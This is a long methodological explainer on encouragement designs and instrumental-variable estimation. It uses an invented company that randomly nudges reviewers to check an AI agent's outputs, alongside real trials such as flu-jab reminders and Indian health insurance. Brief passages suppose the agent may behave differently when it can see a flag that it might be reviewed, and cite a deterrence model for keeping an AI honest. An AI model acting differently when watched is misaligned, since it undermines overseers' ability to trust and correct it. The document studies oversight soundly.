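Many researchers consider an instrument strong enough if F is above 10. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (Londschien, 2025) traces this rule to a 1997 result by Douglas Staiger and James Stock. With one instrument and an expected F above 10, the estimate's bias is at most 10% of the naive comparison's bias, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value at least 85% of the time. This guarantee is fairly loose, and Schochet suggests a threshold of 16.

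An experiment can pass this check and still be too small. Suppose the company stops after 500 outputs, with half of them encouraged. Reviewers look at 25 of the 250 encouraged outputs and none of the other 250. The first stage is 10 points with a standard error of 1.9 points, so F is about 28, well above both thresholds. But the standard error of the effect of review is 27 points, which gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 53 points. The chance of detecting a 5-point effect is about 5%, roughly the same as the chance of a false alarm if review had no effect.

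When only encouraged outputs get reviews, the formula for F simplifies to

F ≈ number of reviews ÷ (1 − review rate among encouraged outputs)

Ten reviews are therefore enough to pass the usual threshold. At the best share, F would be over 1,000 by the time the experiment reached 80% power. Weak instruments are more likely to be a problem when reviewers also choose sessions themselves. With review rates of 6.8% and 3.2%, F is only about 7 after one day.

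### Intervals that work with a weak nudge

The Anderson–Rubin (AR) method, from 1949, gives valid intervals even when the first stage is tiny, because it never divides by the first stage. The analyst picks a possible effect of review, b, and subtracts b from the outcome of every reviewed output. If b is the true effect, this removes the influence of review, so the average outcomes of the encouraged and unencouraged groups should differ only by chance. The analyst rejects b if the averages differ by too much, and the interval consists of every value of b that is not rejected.

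If reviewers ignored nearly all the reminders, subtracting b would hardly change either average. The analyst might then be unable to reject any value of b, and the interval would be infinite. A 95% interval is infinite when F is below about 4. A finite interval would be misleading in this case. Moreira and Schlemper (2026), in *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification*, cite a proof that any method whose intervals are always finite can't guarantee any level of confidence when instruments may be arbitrarily weak.

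Many programs find these intervals by trying a grid of values for b, which can miss part of an interval or cut off an infinite one. Moreira and Schlemper examined 158 analyses from five well-known economic applications and found that, in over 40% of them, a standard command in the statistics package Stata was wrong about whether the interval was finite. With only one coin flip per output, the company can avoid the grid by solving a quadratic equation for the endpoints.

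A version of the method also works when reviews are capped. *Randomization-based confidence sets for the local average treatment effect* (2024) compares the observed result with what other random assignments would have produced. Its confidence sets are exact, even in small samples, if review has the same effect on every output. Subtracting the true effect from the reviewed outputs' outcomes then gives every output's outcome without review, which doesn't depend on who got the reminders. A reminder can therefore take a review from another output without invalidating the confidence sets, provided that reviews don't affect other outputs' outcomes.

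### Should the company always use them?

Keane and Neal (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, recommend the AR test even when the instrument is strong. Their main worry is that the usual standard errors tend to be too small when the estimate is near the naive comparison, which makes biased results look more certain than they are. They also find that when F is between 10 and 20, the naive comparison has a high probability of being closer to the truth than the instrumental estimate.

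Angrist and Kolesár are less worried about weak instruments. They show that a standard 95% interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time, however weak the instrument, as long as endogeneity is below about 0.76. Endogeneity is the correlation between the unobserved causes of treatment and those of the outcome. It never exceeded 0.47 in three well-known studies they examined. For the invented company, their approximation gives about 0.28, even though the naive comparison was wrong by 40 percentage points. The figure is low because reviews are rare and can explain only a little of the variation in faults.

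They also point out that AR intervals are 15% to 32% longer than standard ones when F is 16, and 9% to 18% longer when F is 25. A newer alternative, tF, keeps the usual estimate but widens the interval according to F, by 42% when F is 16 and 25% when F is 25. In *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models* (Li, 2025), the AR interval was shorter than the tF interval in 97% of 127 published analyses.

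If the company's experiment is large enough to detect a 5-point effect, F will be over 1,000 and the AR interval will be less than 1% longer than the standard one, so the company may as well report the AR interval rather than take sides. This also addresses Bansak's warning, because the AR test of whether review has any effect is identical to the test of whether encouragement has any effect, and ordinary sample-size calculations work for that test.

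Angrist and Kolesár show that reporting an experiment's result only if F is above 10 makes bias worse unless the instrument is extremely weak, because this favours samples in which the first stage looked strong by luck. By contrast, checking that reminders raised the review rate roughly halves the median bias.

### Should every output have the same chance of a reminder?

The company could give some outputs a higher chance of a reminder than others. *Constrained Design of a Binary Instrument in a Partially Linear Model* (Morrison, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing these probabilities. It uses a pilot to estimate how likely a reminder is to lead to a review for each kind of output, then calculates the probabilities that minimise an approximation to the variance of the estimated effect. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution, even with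 limits on cost or rules about fairness.

Without constraints, the best design brings each output's chance of review as close as possible to one half. If the budget fixes the average chance of review and all outputs are equally likely to be compliers, the best design encourages each output with the same probability. With no always-reviewed outputs, that probability is κ/c, the same share as before.

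Morrison and colleagues illustrate the method with emergency department admissions. The software proposes either intensive care or a lower level of care, and a doctor can overrule it. The researchers used records of 7,281 real admissions but had to invent how often doctors would comply, so this is a demonstration rather than a trial. Without constraints, the method was statistically efficient but medically unacceptable, because it most often proposed intensive care for the patients who needed it least. Doctors would usually overrule those proposals, so the method had to make more of them to bring those patients' chance of intensive care near one half.

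The researchers therefore added constraints. One required that a higher-risk patient never have a lower chance of a proposal than a lower-risk one. Another limited the expected number of intensive-care patients, and a third required most proposals to go to patients with high predicted risk. The constraints raised the approximate variance by 6% to 87%. But with a 40% budget and the rule about risk, the method still gave more precise estimates than proposing intensive care for the riskiest patients, at every sample size from 1,000 to 6,000.

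The invented company has less to gain from varying the chance of a reminder between groups. Suppose reviewers would follow 80% of reminders about sessions with high risk scores but only 40% of the rest. If high scores make up a quarter of sessions and reviews are capped at 5% of sessions, minimising the same approximate variance still gives both groups about a 10% chance of a reminder. The company may want to send more reminders about risky sessions anyway, for safety rather than precision, because reviews probably prevent more faults there.

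## What if the nudge itself changes the outcome?

The Wald ratio measures the effect of review only if reminders affect the outcome through review alone, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. In the invented company, reminders could also affect the outcome in several other ways.

The agent might see the reminder if the software writes it into a ticket or log that the agent can read. That would hint that a person may check its work, and the agent may act differently even if nobody does. We can't tell from the experiments on announced observation how much its behaviour would change.

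Reviewers might be stricter with sessions that have a reminder, which distorts the ratio in the same way as rushing the reviews of other sessions. If reviews lower the chance of a fault by 25 percentage points in sessions with a reminder and by 20 in the rest, the Wald ratio is about −29 points at the review rates from the displacement example (6.8% and 3.2%).

A reminder can also make someone act without reviewing anything. Suppose the employee who launched the agent gets a reminder and doesn't open the output, but the reminder makes her doubt her instructions, so she rewrites the task. The log shows an unreviewed session, even though she has changed what the agent will do next.

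Finally, the nudge may delay flagged work. If the software holds a session until a reviewer opens it or dismisses the reminder, the agent resumes later, perhaps after a colleague has changed the files it was using. The delay would probably cause faults and make review look less effective than it is, whereas stricter reviews and better instructions would make it look more effective.

### How large is the bias?

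Suppose a reminder changes the chance of a fault by δ (delta) in every encouraged session, whether or not anybody reviews it. The effect of encouragement is then the first stage times the effect of review, plus δ. Dividing by the first stage gives

Wald ratio = effect of review + δ ÷ first stage

In the displacement example, the first stage is 3.6 points. If δ is −0.1 points, or one fewer fault per 1,000 encouraged sessions (one every two days at this company), the estimate shifts by −0.1 ÷ 0.036, or about −2.8 points. In the other direction, a delay that caused a fault in one of every 139 encouraged sessions would completely hide a 20-point benefit. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this bias.

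A tight cap magnifies small violations because it limits the first stage. If the company expanded the pool to 4,000 sessions a day without adding reviews, the first stage would fall to 0.9 points and the same δ would shift the estimate by 11 points. The company can avoid most of this by sending fewer reminders. If reviewers look only at encouraged sessions and the company encourages 10% of sessions, the first stage is 50 points and the shift is 0.2 points. Encouraging the best share of sessions therefore protects against bias as well as noise. *Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) cites simulations suggesting that a strong nudge with a slight direct effect may be preferable to a weak nudge with a smaller one.

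The direct effect can vary between sessions, in which case δ is its average. Jones, in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, uses simple examples to show that in some common situations a nudge is likely to affect people whose treatment it doesn't change. Under a tight cap, the never-reviewed sessions are the main worry because there are so many that a tiny effect on each can add up to more than the effect of the few extra reviews.

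### A trial of flu-jab reminders

A medical trial from the late 1970s shows how this can undermine a result that seems sensible. A primary-care practice attached to a large American teaching hospital randomly chose which of its doctors would get a computer-generated reminder when a patient with an appointment was eligible for a flu jab, for example because the patient was over 65 or had chronic lung disease. Health officials already recommended the vaccine for such patients, so withholding it from a control group would have been hard to justify.

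McDonald, Hui and Tierney (1992), in *Effects of computer reminders for influenza vaccination on morbidity during influenza epidemics*, analysed 4,555 high-risk patients over three winters, during which annual flu cases in the area rose from 1,000 to 71,075. Doctors who got reminders vaccinated eligible patients twice as often. As the epidemics grew, the trend in hospitalisations differed significantly between the two groups of patients, which the researchers thought was most likely due to greater use of the vaccine.

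Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, reanalysed the data for 2,893 patients from 1980, a particularly severe flu season:

| | Doctor got reminders | Doctor didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who got the vaccine | 30.7% | 19.0% | +11.7 points |
| Patients hospitalised for respiratory problems | 7.8% | 9.2% | −1.4 points |

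The Wald ratio is −1.4 ÷ 11.7 = −0.12. Taken at face value, it means the vaccine lowered compliers' chance of hospitalisation by 12 percentage points. That is a large drop given that only 9.2% of patients in the control group went to hospital, although compliers might have been at higher risk than average.

The subtraction that counted faults by type of session also works here. *Transparent Parametrizations of Models for Potential Outcomes* (Richardson, Evans and Robins, 2011) gives the counts. Without a reminder, 30 of 1,389 patients (2.2%) both got the vaccine and went to hospital. All 30 would have been vaccinated with or without a reminder. With a reminder, the figure was 31 of 1,472 (2.1%), which should include the same kind of patient plus any vaccinated compliers who went to hospital. Subtracting the first percentage from the second implies a hospitalisation rate slightly below zero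 for vaccinated compliers. The discrepancy is small enough to be chance, but the estimate of 12 points makes sense only if the vaccine kept essentially every complier out of hospital.

### Who benefited from the reminders?

Hirano and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions and doesn't allow negative rates. When they imposed the exclusion restriction on everyone, the estimated effect on compliers was −8.2 points. They then dropped the restriction for one type of patient at a time.

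They thought the assumption that reminders affect health only through vaccination was least plausible for patients who would have had the vaccine anyway. These patients tended to be older and were more likely to have chronic lung disease. A reminder might prompt a doctor to vaccinate them earlier in the season, tell them how to avoid infection, or give them some other treatment. The assumption was more plausible for patients who would never have had the vaccine. If neither they nor their doctors thought the risk of flu justified a jab, the doctors probably didn't do anything else about it either.

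The model gives these estimates of the reminder's effect on hospitalisation, in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Patients whom the reminder is assumed not to affect | Compliers | Would have the vaccine anyway | Would never have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types of non-complier | −8.2 (6.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Only those who would never have it | −3.7 (7.8) | −5.3 (3.2) | 0 |
| Only those who would have it anyway | −19.6 (14.7) | 0 | +2.2 (2.6) |
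| Neither | −16.8 (16.1) | −5.8 (3.3) | +2.5 (2.7) |

The second row is the version they consider most plausible. In it, the reminder helps patients who would have had the vaccine anyway about as much as it helps compliers. These patients make up 19% of the sample, compared with 12% for compliers, and account for 0.19 × 5.3 = 1.0 points of the total reduction of 1.4. On this estimate, about 70% of the benefit went to patients whose vaccination status the reminder didn't change.

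Some independent evidence suggests that reminders can work this way. *Reminders to physicians from an introspective computer medical record* (1984) describes a two-year trial in a general medicine clinic, where computer reminders affected several kinds of preventive care, including the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia. The flu patients also came from a wider trial of preventive-care reminders, so their doctors may have done more than give flu jabs.

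Hirano and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence in these data that the flu jab helped. This is a reasonable reading, but it's weak evidence against the vaccine. The standard deviations in the second row are so large that the vaccine could easily have been responsible for most of the benefit. They probably still understate the uncertainty, because the trial randomised doctors but the data don't show which patients shared one, so the researchers had to treat every patient as having a different doctor.

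Without the exclusion restriction, the data alone no longer determine the effect on compliers, so the estimates also depend heavily on the form of the model and its prior assumptions. When Richardson and colleagues analysed data from a trial of a cholesterol drug, a small change in the prior considerably changed the estimated average effect, because the data contained no information about how patients who didn't take the drug would have responded to it.

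Even the −8.2 isn't necessarily the effect of the vaccine. Doctors could also have given compliers earlier advice or other treatment, and the model can't separate the effects of those from the effect of the vaccine. The invented company would have the same problem if a reminder led to both a review and a rewritten task in the same session.

### Designing a reminder that does less

The company has an advantage over the medical practice because it controls the software. It can prevent some of these problems, which is much better than trying to correct for them afterwards.

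The reminder should go to the reviewer and stay out of anything the agent can read, including any ticket systems, file names and shared logs that its tools can open. The software should also flip the coin only after the agent has finished the output, so that the reminder can't affect that output. But the outcome is the agent's *next* action, which comes after the coin flip. The reminder therefore has to stay hidden until the software has graded that action, or until the end of the session if the company grades the session too.

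The software could pause every session for the same ten minutes, whether or not it gets a reminder, so that the reminder itself doesn't add a wait. This uses some of the agents' time, but that matters less than using the reviewers' time. If a review takes longer than ten minutes, the extra delay is part of the effect of review.

Reviewers should use the same form for every session, with the same checks in the same order. A form can't make them equally attentive, so it would be better if they didn't know which sessions the software had encouraged them to check. Medical trials often hide from doctors and patients who got the treatment, but Hirano and colleagues note that this is typically impossible in an encouragement design. The company might get close by changing the order of the reviewers' queue instead of showing a reminder. If the software moves a random set of sessions towards the top,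 reviewers will probably open more of them without knowing which ones it moved. A "please check this one" label would be a stronger nudge, but it would also make reviewers more likely to treat the session differently.

It's harder to stop people from rewriting tasks without a review, and the company might not want to. It can at least log every change people make to a session. If people rewrite tasks without a review more often when they get reminders, the analyst shouldn't drop those sessions, because that would bring selection bias back. The analyst could instead redefine the treatment as any human intervention, whether or not the person read the output first. The analyst would then be estimating the broader effect of human intervention, but wouldn't attribute the effect of rewriting to review.

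### Testing outputs that nobody can review

If a group of sessions can't be reviewed, a reminder can't affect them through review. Any difference in fault rates between encouraged and unencouraged sessions in that group must come from the reminder's direct effect or from chance. Economists call this comparison a zero-first-stage test.

van Kippersluis and Rietveld go a step further and use the difference as an estimate of δ, which they then use to correct the original result. One of their examples concerns Catholic high schools in the US. Researchers had considered using being Catholic as a nudge, since it makes a student more likely to attend one. This gave an estimate that attending a Catholic high school raised the chance of going to college by 41 percentage points. But being Catholic was also associated with going to college among students who had been in public schools in the eighth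 grade, almost none of whom went on to a Catholic high school. Correcting for that direct effect cut the estimate from 41 points to 6, with a standard error of about 7.

The correction assumes that the direct effect is the same in both groups, which is a strong assumption for students who chose different schools. The method works best when something other than choice makes the first stage zero. The company can arrange this by locking a random set of sessions so that reviewers can't open them, while the software handles reminders as usual. It should exclude sessions that must be reviewed, and it would have to accept that nobody could step in if a locked session looked dangerous.

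The company can use locked sessions to check whether the agent reacts to the flag or whether waiting causes faults. Nobody reviews locked sessions, so the company needs the review times and correction rates to check whether reviewers are stricter with flagged sessions.

The test also needs a lot of data. With 10,000 locked sessions, half of them encouraged, and a fault rate of about 10%, the estimate of δ has a standard error of 0.6 points. If the first stage is 50 points, correcting for δ adds a standard error of 1.2 points to the estimated effect of review, which is tolerable. If the first stage is 3.6 points, it adds 17 points. An 80% chance of detecting a δ of 0.1 points would require about 2.8 million locked sessions, or nearly eight years of the company's output. So when the first stage is small, failing to detect δ is not very reassuring.

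### What can the logs rule out?

The earlier check for a negative number of faults belongs to a set of inequalities that an analyst can test without locking any sessions. Bai, Huang and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Sharp Testable Implications of Encouragement Designs*, derive them for designs with several nudges and treatments. With one yes-or-no nudge and one yes-or-no treatment, the inequalities reduce to a pair that earlier researchers had found. For any outcome, the share of sessions that were reviewed and had that outcome must be at least as large in the encouraged group as in the unencouraged group, and the share that were unreviewed and had that outcome must be at least as large in the unencouraged group as in the encouraged group.

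In the company, the outcome is either a fault or no fault, so there are four comparisons. With the original numbers, from before the cap, they look like this:

| Share of sessions that are | Encouraged | Unencouraged | Which must be at least as large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, with a fault | 6% | 4% | Encouraged |
| Reviewed, without a fault | 24% | 6% | Encouraged |
| Unreviewed, with a fault | 2% | 8% | Unencouraged |
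| Unreviewed, without a fault | 68% | 82% | Unencouraged |

The data satisfy all four inequalities, but they could do so even if the exclusion restriction were badly wrong. Suppose reminders made reviewers stricter and halved the faults in always-reviewed sessions, from 20 to 10. The share of encouraged sessions that were reviewed and had a fault would fall from 6% to 4%, which still satisfies the first inequality, and the other three would also hold. The Wald ratio would be −30 points, although the true effect on compliers is −20.

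Bai and colleagues prove that the inequalities are "sharp", meaning that any data which satisfy them could have come from a world where all the assumptions are true. When the logged values of Z, D and Y satisfy the inequalities, no other test of those values can show whether the reminder has a direct effect.

A failure is more informative, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the inequalities test random assignment, the exclusion restriction and monotonicity together. Since the company knows that its software randomised correctly, it would suspect one of the other two, or interference between sessions.

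The result can be inconclusive. In the flu data, the figures of 2.2% and 2.1% violate the first inequality only slightly. With a uniform prior, Richardson and colleagues put the probability of a real violation among vaccinated patients at 54%.

If reviewers look only at encouraged sessions, the test is weaker still. It requires only that the share of encouraged sessions that are both unreviewed and faulty is no larger than the share of unencouraged sessions that are faulty. Suppose reviewers look at half of the encouraged sessions, and 10% of unencouraged sessions have a fault. The data would fail the test only if more than 20% of the unreviewed encouraged sessions had a fault.

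The newer inequalities could be useful if the company tried two kinds of reminder, one asking for a quick look and the other for a full review. Bai and colleagues applied theirs to a French experiment that assigned jobseekers to one of three counselling programmes. The original researchers had treated assignment to the usual programme as neutral, but the data were inconsistent with that assumption. Being assigned to the usual programme seems to have made it more attractive to at least some people. The company could similarly test whether sending no reminder is neutral, or whether reviewers take it as a sign that a quick look is enough.

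### How to report what remains

Since no test can show that δ is zero, the company should report how its estimate would change for other values of δ. For a chosen δ, the corrected effect of review is the Wald ratio minus δ divided by the first stage. The table applies this correction to three designs, each of which has an estimated effect of −20 points if the analyst assumes no direct effect.

| Assumed δ | First stage of 50 points | First stage of 10 points | First stage of 3.6 points |
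|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| −0.1 points | −19.8 | −19 | −17.2 |
| −0.5 points | −19 | −15 | −6.1 |
| −1 point | −18 | −10 | +7.8 |

The confidence interval shifts by the same amount, so the company can report a range that covers the intervals for all its plausible values of δ. It should choose those values before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempting to decide that δ is probably small. If it has estimated δ from locked sessions, it should widen the range to include the uncertainty in that estimate.

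Some readers may find it easier to judge a ratio than a value of δ. Spieker, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding the local average treatment effect in an instrumental variable analysis*, define γ (gamma) as the nudge's effect on people who don't engage with it, divided by its effect on people who do. If nobody can engage without the nudge,

effect on those who engage = effect of encouragement ÷ [γ + (1 − γ) × first stage]

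They apply this to a six-month trial in which people with type 2 diabetes received text messages about self-care. Some messages asked for a reply, but a patient who never replied could still have learned from them. The messages lowered HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by 0.76 percentage points on average. The estimated effect on a patient who answered every message was 0.94 points if γ was 0, 0.84 if γ was 0.5, and 0.76 if γ was 1. The range is narrow because patients answered 81% of the messages on average. In the company's design with a first stage of 10 points, the same calculation gives a range from −20 to −2. These figures include the reminder's direct effect on reviewed sessions, so they aren't estimates of review alone unless γ is 0.

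The range from 0 to 1 also assumes that the nudge affects both groups in the same direction, and that it affects the group that engages at least as much as the other group. This assumption can fail if waiting adds faults while review prevents them, and the true effect of review is then larger than the Wald ratio. The company should therefore include positive values of δ in its table unless it has made sure that flagged sessions wait no longer than the rest.

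## Does the estimate say what more review would do?

Even if reminders affect the agent only through review, the Wald ratio describes the effect of the reviews that reminders moved from one session to another. But a company thinking of hiring more reviewers wants to know the effect of reviews that nobody has time to do yet.

### Which outputs does the estimate describe?

The estimate leaves out the mandatory reviews and most routine work, because a reminder doesn't change whether anyone reviews those sessions. The company can't identify individual compliers, but it can describe them as a group.

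The method is the same subtraction that counted the compliers' faults, applied to something the software recorded before the coin flip, such as a high risk score:

share of compliers with a high score = (share of encouraged sessions with both a review and a high score − the same share for unencouraged sessions) ÷ first stage

In the displacement example, reviewers looked at 34 of the 500 encouraged sessions and 16 of the 500 unencouraged ones. Suppose 24 of the 34 had high scores, and 15 of the 16. The encouraged half then has 18 more reviews than the other half, and 9 of those 18 are of high-score sessions. With 250 high-score sessions in the pool, the full breakdown is:

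| Type | Share of all sessions | Share with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Always-reviewed | 3.2% | 94% |
| Compliers | 3.6% | 50% |
| Never-reviewed | 93.2% | 22% |
| All sessions | 100% | 25% |

Compliers are twice as likely as the average session to have a high score, but far less likely than sessions that get a review with or without encouragement. The compliers' row uses the same weights as the Wald ratio, so it describes the mix of sessions that the ratio applies to.

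Reweighting the estimate with this table gives an average for the whole pool only if the effect on compliers in each score group matches the average effect in that group. Suppose the Wald ratio is −30 points for high-score sessions and −10 for the rest. Half the compliers are high-score sessions, so the overall estimate is −20. Only a quarter of the pool is high-score sessions, so reweighting gives 0.25 × −30 + 0.75 × −10 = −15 points.

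The reweighted estimate can't be right, because it implies that reviewing all 1,000 sessions would prevent 150 faults, when only 120 sessions would have a fault without review. The reweighting assumes that compliers respond to review like other sessions with the same score. But reviewers follow the reminders that seem worthwhile, partly for reasons that nobody logs, so a low-score complier is probably riskier than a typical low-score session.

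### How wide are the worst-case limits?

Without a cap, the worst-case limits on the average effect across all sessions were −12 and +68 points. A cap widens this range. Suppose the reviewed sessions in the displacement example have a fault rate of 30% and would have had a rate of 50% without review.

If every session got a review, the fault rate would be between 2.0% and 95.2%. This range comes from the encouraged half, where the 34 reviewed sessions have 10.2 faults in total on average and the other 466 might have had anywhere from 0 to 466 with review. If no session got a review, the fault rate would be between 10.4% and 13.6%. This range comes from the unencouraged half, where the 484 unreviewed sessions have 52 faults and the other 16 might have had anywhere from 0 to 16 without review. Subtracting the second range from the first puts the average effect of review between −11.6 and +84.8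 percentage points.

The range is 96.4 points wide. In general,

width = (1 − review rate with encouragement) + review rate without encouragement = 1 − first stage

for any outcome between 0 and 1. Without an experiment the width would be 100 points, so the random reminders have removed only 3.6 of them. Running the experiment for longer doesn't help, because these limits already treat the observed rates as exact.

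Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2016), in *Going beyond LATE*, credit limits of this kind to the economist Charles Manski and review the assumptions that might narrow them. Monotonicity doesn't narrow them at all. Assumptions about outcomes do:

| Extra assumption | Limits on the average effect | When it would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.6 to +84.8 points | |
| With review, the unreviewed encouraged sessions would have a fault rate no higher than the reviewed ones | −11.6 to +19.6 points | Reviewers give bad advice about routine work |
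| Review doesn't raise the average fault rate among sessions whose review status the reminder doesn't change | −11.6 to −0.7 points | Corrections backfire or interrupt work that was going well |

The last assumption is about averages, so it can hold even if review causes faults in some sessions. Chen and colleagues prefer it because it is more plausible than assuming that the treatment never harms anybody. For assumptions that rank the types, like the one in the second row, they suggest comparing the types' characteristics before treatment, as the table of risk scores does. Never-reviewed sessions have lower scores than the others, which is some reason to expect that they would have fewer faults if they were reviewed.

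Chen and colleagues applied their methods to Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. About 73% of those assigned a place in a randomised study enrolled. Under their assumptions, the programme raised participants' average weekly earnings by between $29 and $43. For all eligible applicants, the range was $25 to $201. The upper limit is much less useful for the whole group because more than a quarter of applicants would never have enrolled, and the corresponding share in the company's pool is 93%.

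### Could a model fill the gap?

Economists also use marginal treatment effect models, which give a single answer instead of a range. In these models, sessions are ordered by how hard it is to get somebody to review them, from 0 for the session reviewers would open first to 1 for the one they would open last. The marginal treatment effect is the effect of review at each position in this order. In the example without a cap, the reminders raised the review rate from 10% to 30%, so the LATE is the average effect between positions 0.1 and 0.3. An analyst who knew the effect at every position could predict the result of any review rate.

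Chen and colleagues point out that lining up the sessions requires no assumptions beyond the usual LATE ones. But it also doesn't narrow the bounds. The analyst has to assume a shape for the curve, and the answer can depend almost entirely on that choice.

Extrapolating with a straight line can give impossible fault rates. In the example without a cap, the fault rate with review was 40% for always-reviewed sessions and 10% for compliers. A line through those two averages reaches zero at position 0.25 and falls to −150% at the end. Without review, the rates were 30% for compliers and about 3% for never-reviewed sessions, and the line through them also goes below zero. The difference between the two lines gives an average effect of −62 points, far beyond the worst-case limit of −12.

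A curve that can't go below zero would avoid this absurdity, but the analyst's choice of curve would still determine the answer for the last 70% of sessions, because reminders never got anybody to review them.

The company isn't planning to review everything. If it is considering raising the cap from 5% to 10%, it mainly needs to know how review would change the next 50 sessions in line, and it can learn this by raising the cap.

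### What would a higher cap change?

A higher cap reaches different sessions. *A Bayesian Analysis of Two-Stage Randomized Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Ohnishi and Sabbaghi, 2022) allows a unit's type to depend on how many others in its group get an offer. The company's sessions could similarly change type with the cap. A slightly odd session might be never-reviewed at a cap of 2%, a complier at 5%, and always-reviewed at 10%. The estimate at 5% therefore leaves out some of the sessions that a cap of 10% would reach. If reviewers start with the most alarming sessions, each extra review will probably prevent fewer faults.

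The quality of review may also change, and the direction depends on how the company raises the cap. Hiring experienced reviewers could maintain or improve quality, but telling the existing reviewers to work twice as fast would produce the kind of hurried reviews that made the reminders harmful.

Finally, more review may affect sessions that nobody reviews, by changing what the AI expects or learns. In the deterrence model that Agarwal, Lin and colleagues use, doubling the share of outputs audited halves the penalty needed to keep the AI honest. More reviews also produce more corrections to store in memory or use in training.

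An experiment within one pool can't detect this kind of change. Suppose the company tells its agents that reviewers now check 10% of sessions, and this lowers the chance of a fault by 1 percentage point in every session. The fault rate falls equally in the encouraged and unencouraged halves, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does the Wald ratio. The experiment would miss a reduction of 10 faults a day, as many as the company's 50 reviews prevent.

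### Randomising the cap

The company has to compare pools to measure changes that affect a whole pool. Ohnishi and Sabbaghi trace the standard approach, the two-stage randomised design, to a 2008 paper by Hudgens and Halloran. The first stage randomly assigns each group to a policy, and the second randomises individuals within the group.

Suppose the company divides its agents among 30 teams, each with its own reviewers and about 1,000 sessions a month. It removes the sessions with mandatory reviews, then randomly assigns ten teams to each of three caps: 2%, 5% and 10%. Within every team, the software gives each session a 50% chance of a reminder. The share of reminders should be the same at every cap, or the comparison between teams would mix the effects of more review and more reminders.

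Here are some invented results, averaged over enough teams to remove the noise:

| Cap | Review rate, encouraged | Review rate, unencouraged | Fault rate, encouraged | Fault rate, unencouraged | Fault rate, all | Wald ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 11.2% | 11.8% | 11.5% | −25 points |
| 5% | 8% | 2% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.5% | −20 points |
| 10% | 16% | 4% | 8.1% | 9.9% | 9.0% | −15 points |

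The design identifies three effects:

- **Direct effect:** the difference that a session's own reminder makes at a given cap. It comes from comparing encouraged and unencouraged sessions in the same teams. At a cap of 10%, it is 8.1 − 9.9 = −1.8 points.
- **Spillover effect:** the difference that the team's cap makes to sessions with the same reminder status. It comes from comparing teams. Raising the cap from 5% to 10% changes the fault rate of unencouraged sessions by 9.9 − 11.1 = −1.2 points.
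- **Overall effect:** the difference that the cap makes to all sessions together. Raising it from 5% to 10% changes the fault rate by 9.0 − 10.5 = −1.5 points.

The direct effect of −1.8 points and the spillover of −1.2 points add up, so an encouraged session at a cap of 10% has a fault rate 3 points lower than an unencouraged session at a cap of 5%.

A decision about hiring depends on the overall effect. Going from 5% to 10% takes 50 extra reviews per 1,000 sessions and prevents 15 faults. An analyst with data from only the 5% teams would have multiplied the 50 reviews by 20 percentage points and predicted that they would prevent only 10 faults.

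The prediction is too low in this case, even though each review prevents fewer faults at the higher cap. At 5%, 50 reviews directly prevent 10 faults, and at 10%, 100 reviews directly prevent 15. Raising the cap prevents 15 more faults in total, but the extra reviews directly prevent only 5 of them. The other 10 come from a change that affects every session in the team, perhaps because its agents expect more review or have more corrections in their shared memory. With different numbers, the prediction could have been too high.

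### What counts as a spillover?

In most two-stage experiments, the groups differ in how many people get an offer, so spillovers come from other people's treatment. In the company's version, a higher cap also makes a session more likely to get its own review. The spillover effect of −1.2 points therefore combines the effect of those extra reviews with the effect of the change across the whole team.

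The company can separate the two by locking a small random set of sessions in every team, because a locked session's own review status is the same at every cap. In this example, the fault rate in locked sessions would be 1 percentage point lower at a cap of 10% than at 5%, which accounts for the 10 faults per 1,000 sessions.

Dividing the spillover effect by the change in review rates doesn't reliably give the effect of a review. For unencouraged sessions, the review rate rises by 2 points as the cap goes from 5% to 10%, so the ratio is −1.2 ÷ 2, or −60 points. No review in the example is nearly that effective. *Causal Inference with Interference and Noncompliance in Two-Stage Randomized Experiments* (Imai, Jiang and Malani, 2021) develops ratios for both direct and spillover effects. The spillover ratio requires that a group's policy has no effect on people whose own treatment it doesn't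 change. Imai and colleagues warn that this assumption is likely to fail if offers affect other people's take-up and treatment also affects other people's outcomes.

Their condition for the direct ratio is easier to satisfy. It requires that a reminder that doesn't change whether a session is reviewed also doesn't change that session's outcome by moving reviews elsewhere. When reviewers use all their time with or without reminders, a reminder moves one review from one session to another and leaves the team's total number of reviews unchanged. Any effect that depends only on that total is therefore the same for encouraged and unencouraged sessions, and cancels out.

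### Health insurance in Indian villages

Imai and colleagues developed these methods for a trial of India's national health insurance scheme, which paid for hospital stays. The researchers offered essentially free enrolment to some households above the poverty line that wouldn't normally have qualified. They wanted to know how insurance affected the households that had it and whether it affected their neighbours.

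An earlier presentation of the work, Imai, Jiang and Malani (2019), in *Causal Inference with Interference and Noncompliance in Two-Stage Randomized Controlled Trials*, describes 10,879 households in 435 villages. In half of the villages, 80% of households got the offer, and in the other half 40% did. The results below give equal weight to each household, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Estimate |
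|---|---|
| Effect of being in an 80% village on enrolment, for households with an offer | +8.6 points (5.3) |
| The same, for households without an offer | +4.5 points (2.8) |
| Effect of insurance on compliers' hospital spending, 80% villages | −1,649 rupees (1,061) |
| The same, 40% villages | +1,984 rupees (1,215) |

None of these is twice its standard error. But the effect of insurance differs between the two kinds of village by about 3,600 rupees, with a standard error of about 1,600 if we treat the two groups of villages as independent. If we give each village equal weight, the difference is about 4,200 rupees, again just over two standard errors. This is moderate evidence that the effect of having insurance depends on how many neighbours could get it. The 2021 article's summary is "some evidence of spillover effects".

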